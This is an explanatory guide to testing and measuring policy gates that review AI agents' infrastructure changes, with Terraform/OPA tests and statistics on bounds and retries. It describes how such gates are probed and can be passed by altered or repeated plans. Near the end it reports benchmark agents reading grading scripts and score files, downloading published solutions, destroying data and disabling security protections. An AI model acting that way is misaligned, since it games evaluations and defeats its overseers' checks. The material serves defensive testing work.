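*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured how well different checks handle changes made while an agent is working. The study implemented 16 kinds of infrastructure operation on a database and had another program alter the data just before each write. Some alterations made the agent's action unsafe, and others were harmless.

| Check at the moment of writing | Unsafe writes | Safe writes blocked after a harmless change |
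|---|---|---|
| Has anything in the system changed? | none | 100% |
| Has this record's version changed? | none | 80% |
| Do the conditions for this action still hold? | none | none |

When the program checked in a separate step before the write, 45.5% of writes were unsafe. Checking the conditions gave the best results in the table, but it missed all five hazards that the researchers had left out of the listed conditions.

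The owner therefore needs at least two tests. In the first, the gate approves a plan to change the database's backup period from 7 days to 14. She then raises the period to 30, and the pipeline must stop. In the second, she changes only an unrelated tag after the approval. Stopping in this case is safe but wastes time, so she should record how often it happens.

Zheng and colleagues also compared two sources for the version number. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen. There were no unsafe writes when the surrounding software recorded the number. The pipeline should likewise record the state's serial number and the plan's hash itself.

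An owner can also run tests based on the broker that He and Yu describe, by trying to apply a plan with an approval that belongs to another plan, has expired, predates the current policy or has been withdrawn.

### Effects that the rules cannot check

The tests for condition 3 should include a permission policy whose text isn't known yet, a provisioner, an edited startup script and a run limited to chosen resources. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' mistakes that includes attempts to run migrations against a production database. Such a migration makes a good test because a Terraform plan wouldn't show the change to the data.

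Oathpost had a related gap. If a request had no destination, the service treated a rule about permitted destinations as not applicable and allowed the request. For each rule, an owner should have at least one test in which that rule, and no other, refuses the plan.

When the correct result is to ask a person, the owner should also test what happens if nobody answers. The change must not go ahead after a timeout.

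### Altering known bad plans

A rule may refuse the exact plan its author had in mind but admit a slightly different one with the same effect. The owner can take each known bad plan and change its details:

| Known bad plan | Altered version |
|---|---|
| Terraform deletes the shop's database and then creates an empty one | Terraform creates the new database before deleting the old one |
| The database becomes public | Terraform won't know the setting until the apply |
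| The backup period drops to zero days | it drops to one day |
| One run deletes three dashboards | three runs delete two dashboards each in one week |

The gate should refuse every altered version, although in the last case only the third run breaks the weekly limit. The owner should also add harmless plans, such as one that lengthens the backup period to 14 days, because otherwise a policy that refuses everything would pass the test.

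OPA can run these tests after every policy edit. The following test uses a saved input document in which Terraform replaces the database, and reverses the order of the two actions:

```rego
package agent.gate_test
import data.agent.gate

test_create_first_replacement if {
    altered := json.patch(data.fixtures.replace_database, [{
        "op": "replace",
        "path": "/plan/resource_changes/0/change/actions",
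        "value": ["create", "delete"],
    }])
    msg := "aws_db_instance.shop: the plan would delete stored data"
    msg in gate.deny with input as altered
}
```

The test checks for a particular message instead of checking that `allow` is false. The allow-list also refuses this plan, so `allow` would stay false even if someone had deleted the data-store rule.

The owner can look for gaps in the tests by running them against a copy of the policy with small changes. *A Survey of Access Control Misconfiguration Detection Techniques* (2023) describes this method, called mutation testing. For example, she could raise the limit on deletions per run from two to three. If every test still gives the same result, none of them covers a plan with exactly three deletions.

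Shaw made 350 such changes to Oathpost's two policy engines and the code they share. Of the 343 altered versions that loaded, 86 (25%) passed every test. Some changes had no effect on behaviour, so the share that reveals real gaps in the tests may be lower than 25%. Five errors in shared code affected both engines in the same way, and only expected results written in advance revealed them. A person should therefore write down the correct verdict for each important test.

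The saved evidence needs to include the full input as well as the verdict. Shaw also removed arguments from requests before the requests reached the decision service. In 97 of 217 cases the verdict stayed the same, and only a comparison with the original request showed that arguments were missing. A gate with that fault would keep giving correct verdicts until somebody added a rule that needed the missing value.

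### Measuring the gate in use

Once agents start to use the gate, the owner can follow five measures:

| Measure | Definition | Bad trend |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans admitted | admitted harmful plans divided by all harmful plans submitted | any increase, especially after a change of policy or model |
| Harmless plans blocked | blocked harmless plans divided by all harmless plans submitted | a rise, or a sudden fall to zero |
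| Overrides per hundred runs | overrides divided by runs, times 100 | a rise, or one rule causing most of them |
| Age of open exceptions | days since somebody first granted each exception | the oldest keep getting older through renewals |
| Time to detect an outside change | time from the audit log entry to the first alert | longer delays, or changes that never cause an alert |

A sudden fall in blocked plans may mean that a rule has stopped working, but it can also have a harmless cause. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026) tested fixed limits on changes that models proposed to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers. The limits took effect at 1.63% of decision steps overall, but at 5.2% for one small model and never for the best large ones. Replacing an agent's model could therefore change the share of plans blocked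 even if the gate stays the same.

The first two measures require someone to judge which plans were harmful. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that the shares of actions a system allows and blocks are not error rates, and that calculating error rates requires examples with known labels or an independent review.

Reviewing only admitted plans can make the gate look more effective than it is. Suppose agents submit 1,000 plans in a month, ten of them harmful, and the gate admits all the harmless plans and five of the harmful ones. Only 0.5% of the admitted plans are harmful, even though the gate missed half of the harmful plans. The owner should therefore review a random sample of both admitted and refused plans, and regularly submit known bad plans to the test pipeline.

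An engineer testing the gate should count blocked plans for the policy as a whole. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) recommends measuring interruptions per action instead of false alarms per rule. If ten rules each wrongly block 1% of harmless plans, and their errors are independent, the policy blocks 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, of harmless plans.

Overrides need review too. If people override one rule every week and the changes turn out well, the rule is probably too strict. If they override many rules just before deadlines, they may be approving changes they haven't read.

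To measure detection time, the owner can change a tag on a disposable resource by hand each week. If no alert arrives, she should record the change as undetected instead of leaving it out of the average.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the gate refuses every harmful plan in a test. If each such plan had a probability p of getting through, the gate would refuse n independent plans in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which that probability falls to 5%:

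p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 plans, the bound is about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in medical literature to 1975. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) applies the rule to agents that operate networks and concludes that a claim of less than 1% damage needs a few hundred runs without damage.

Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how many harmful plans the agents submit:

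| Comparable harmful proposals | Admissions that the test result still allows |
|---|---|
| 50 a day | one every two days |
| one a day | one every 100 days |
| one a month | one every eight years |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate may be much lower. But lowering the bound to one admission a year at 50 harmful proposals a day would take about 55,000 test plans without a failure. The owner can usually reduce the risk more by reducing the number of harmful proposals, for instance with clearer requests, and by limiting the damage one admission can do.

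The calculation also requires independent plans. A fixed rule gives the same verdict on the same input, so running 60 plans five times is still a test of 60 plans, and the bound is 5%. Ten versions of one database deletion may all depend on the same line of policy, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated plans. The altered plans are good for finding gaps, but the 1% figure applies only if the sample resembles what the agents will submit.

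If one of the 300 plans gets through, the owner can't just fix the rule and rerun the same 300, because she has now fitted the policy to those plans. Such fitting may help little with new cases. *AgentTrust* (2026) used one set of cases to write rules for cloud, Kubernetes and software-delivery actions, then tested them on cases it had held back. The rules raised accuracy on the held-back cases only from 48% to 56%.

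Somebody else should therefore keep part of the test secret from the people who write the rules. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did this when it tested auto mode, the model that Anthropic uses to review Claude Code's actions. After Anthropic improved it, auto mode caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

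### Why past incidents are not enough

Test plans can draw on past incidents and on the vague requests in UnderSpecBench, the benchmark by Ji and colleagues. But nothing refused the agent's deletion at PocketOS, so the incident record contains only one attempt. A gate would have refused the deletion, and the agent might then have tried something else, which replaying the recorded deletion would not test.

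*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much retries matter in tests of dangerous abilities. In its example, a task has four steps, and an agent has failed all ten of its tests at each step. The evaluators want 97.5% confidence that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task. The test results support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

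When the gate refuses a cloud agent's change, the changes it admitted earlier usually stay in place. Suppose a harmful result in the shop takes two changes, opening the network to the internet and then moving the database into it, and the gate wrongly admits 1% of attempts at each. An agent that makes 20 attempts has about a 1.7% chance of completing both. If every refusal also reversed the earlier change, the chance would be about 0.2%.

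These figures depend on the agent's chance at each step never rising above the rate measured in the test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this. An agent that learns from refusal messages may do better on its tenth attempt than on its first. A fixed rule will keep refusing an identical plan but may admit a revised one.

The owner can test the gate by giving an agent a forbidden task in the test account and letting it continue after each refusal. She should count the whole task as one trial, however many attempts the agent makes, and check the final state of the account as well as each verdict.

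She should also test any limit on retries. Claude Code leaves auto mode and asks the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) recommends rate limits and automatic cut-offs for agents that manage Kubernetes, but reports no measurements of how well his design works.

### What the Sovereign Assurance Boundary test measured

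He and Yu's Sovereign Assurance Boundary is one of the few published designs that resemble a complete gate and come with test results. The prototype admitted unsafe actions at a rate of 0.4%. He and Yu ran their 500 labelled actions through it five times, making 2,500 attempts, and also timed its steps:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time for a decision by fixed rules | 1.84 ms |
| Median time with three automated validators | 185 ms |
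| Time for a withdrawn approval to reach the brokers (95th percentile) | 12.4 ms |

The checks themselves take 1.84 milliseconds per plan, so they need not slow an agent down. After every policy edit, an owner could run the rules on 500 saved plans in about a second.

The 0.4% rate of unsafe admissions is harder to interpret. If it is a share of all 2,500 attempts, it equals ten admissions, which could be two actions admitted in all five runs. For two failures among 500 different actions, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.3%. He and Yu also don't report how many of the 500 actions were unsafe. If 100 were, two admissions would mean that the prototype missed 2% of them.

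Because the cloud services were simulations on one workstation, the results don't show how the system would handle slow cloud interfaces, missing permissions or an agent that adapts to refusals.

### What InfraBench shows about the agents

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents rather than a gate. It gave each of 18 combinations of agent software and model three attempts at each of 12 infrastructure tasks, such as repairing a storage system or a database. The agents had full administrator access to the test machines. The best combination, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, completed 77.8% of its attempts perfectly.

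| What the checks covered | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The system works after the repair | 1,276 of 1,395 (91.5%) |
| The repair survives a restart or a reapplied configuration | 131 of 162 (80.9%) |
| The agent has cleaned up afterwards | 189 of 486 (38.9%) |

All the cleanup checks come from two tasks, so 38.9% is not a general rate for agents. In one task, the agents restored the service but almost always left a marker showing that the incident was still open.

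A gate can let an agent leave temporary servers behind, because it checks whether each change is permitted, not whether the agent has finished the job. It may make the problem worse if its limits on deletions block the removal of those servers. An owner should include legitimate cleanup among the harmless test plans and regularly count unused resources.

Gao and colleagues also used a model to look for risky actions in the agents' logs. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands, or 0.16%. Three destroyed files or data, and two switched off a security protection across a whole deployment. Gao and colleagues warn that the share isn't a risk rate, because unflagged commands hadn't necessarily been judged safe.

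The other 22 flagged commands were aimed at the benchmark's grading system. One combination ran the grading script and read the files that held its scores, and another downloaded the published solution. The shop's owner should therefore keep her test plans and expected verdicts where the agent can't read them.

### Evidence from real use in 2026

There is little field data on fixed gates for agents' infrastructure changes, and neither He and Yu's test nor InfraBench measured a gate in production. The closest large set of figures from 2026 comes from Anthropic's auto mode, which is a learned check and mostly reviews coding work. At Gusto, which uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May have had at least one refusal. Auto mode therefore intervenes regularly, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the refusals were correct.

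Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work, so the gap may not be entirely due to auto mode. Because Anthropic looked only at flagged sessions, the percentages don't measure how often harm occurs in ordinary ones.
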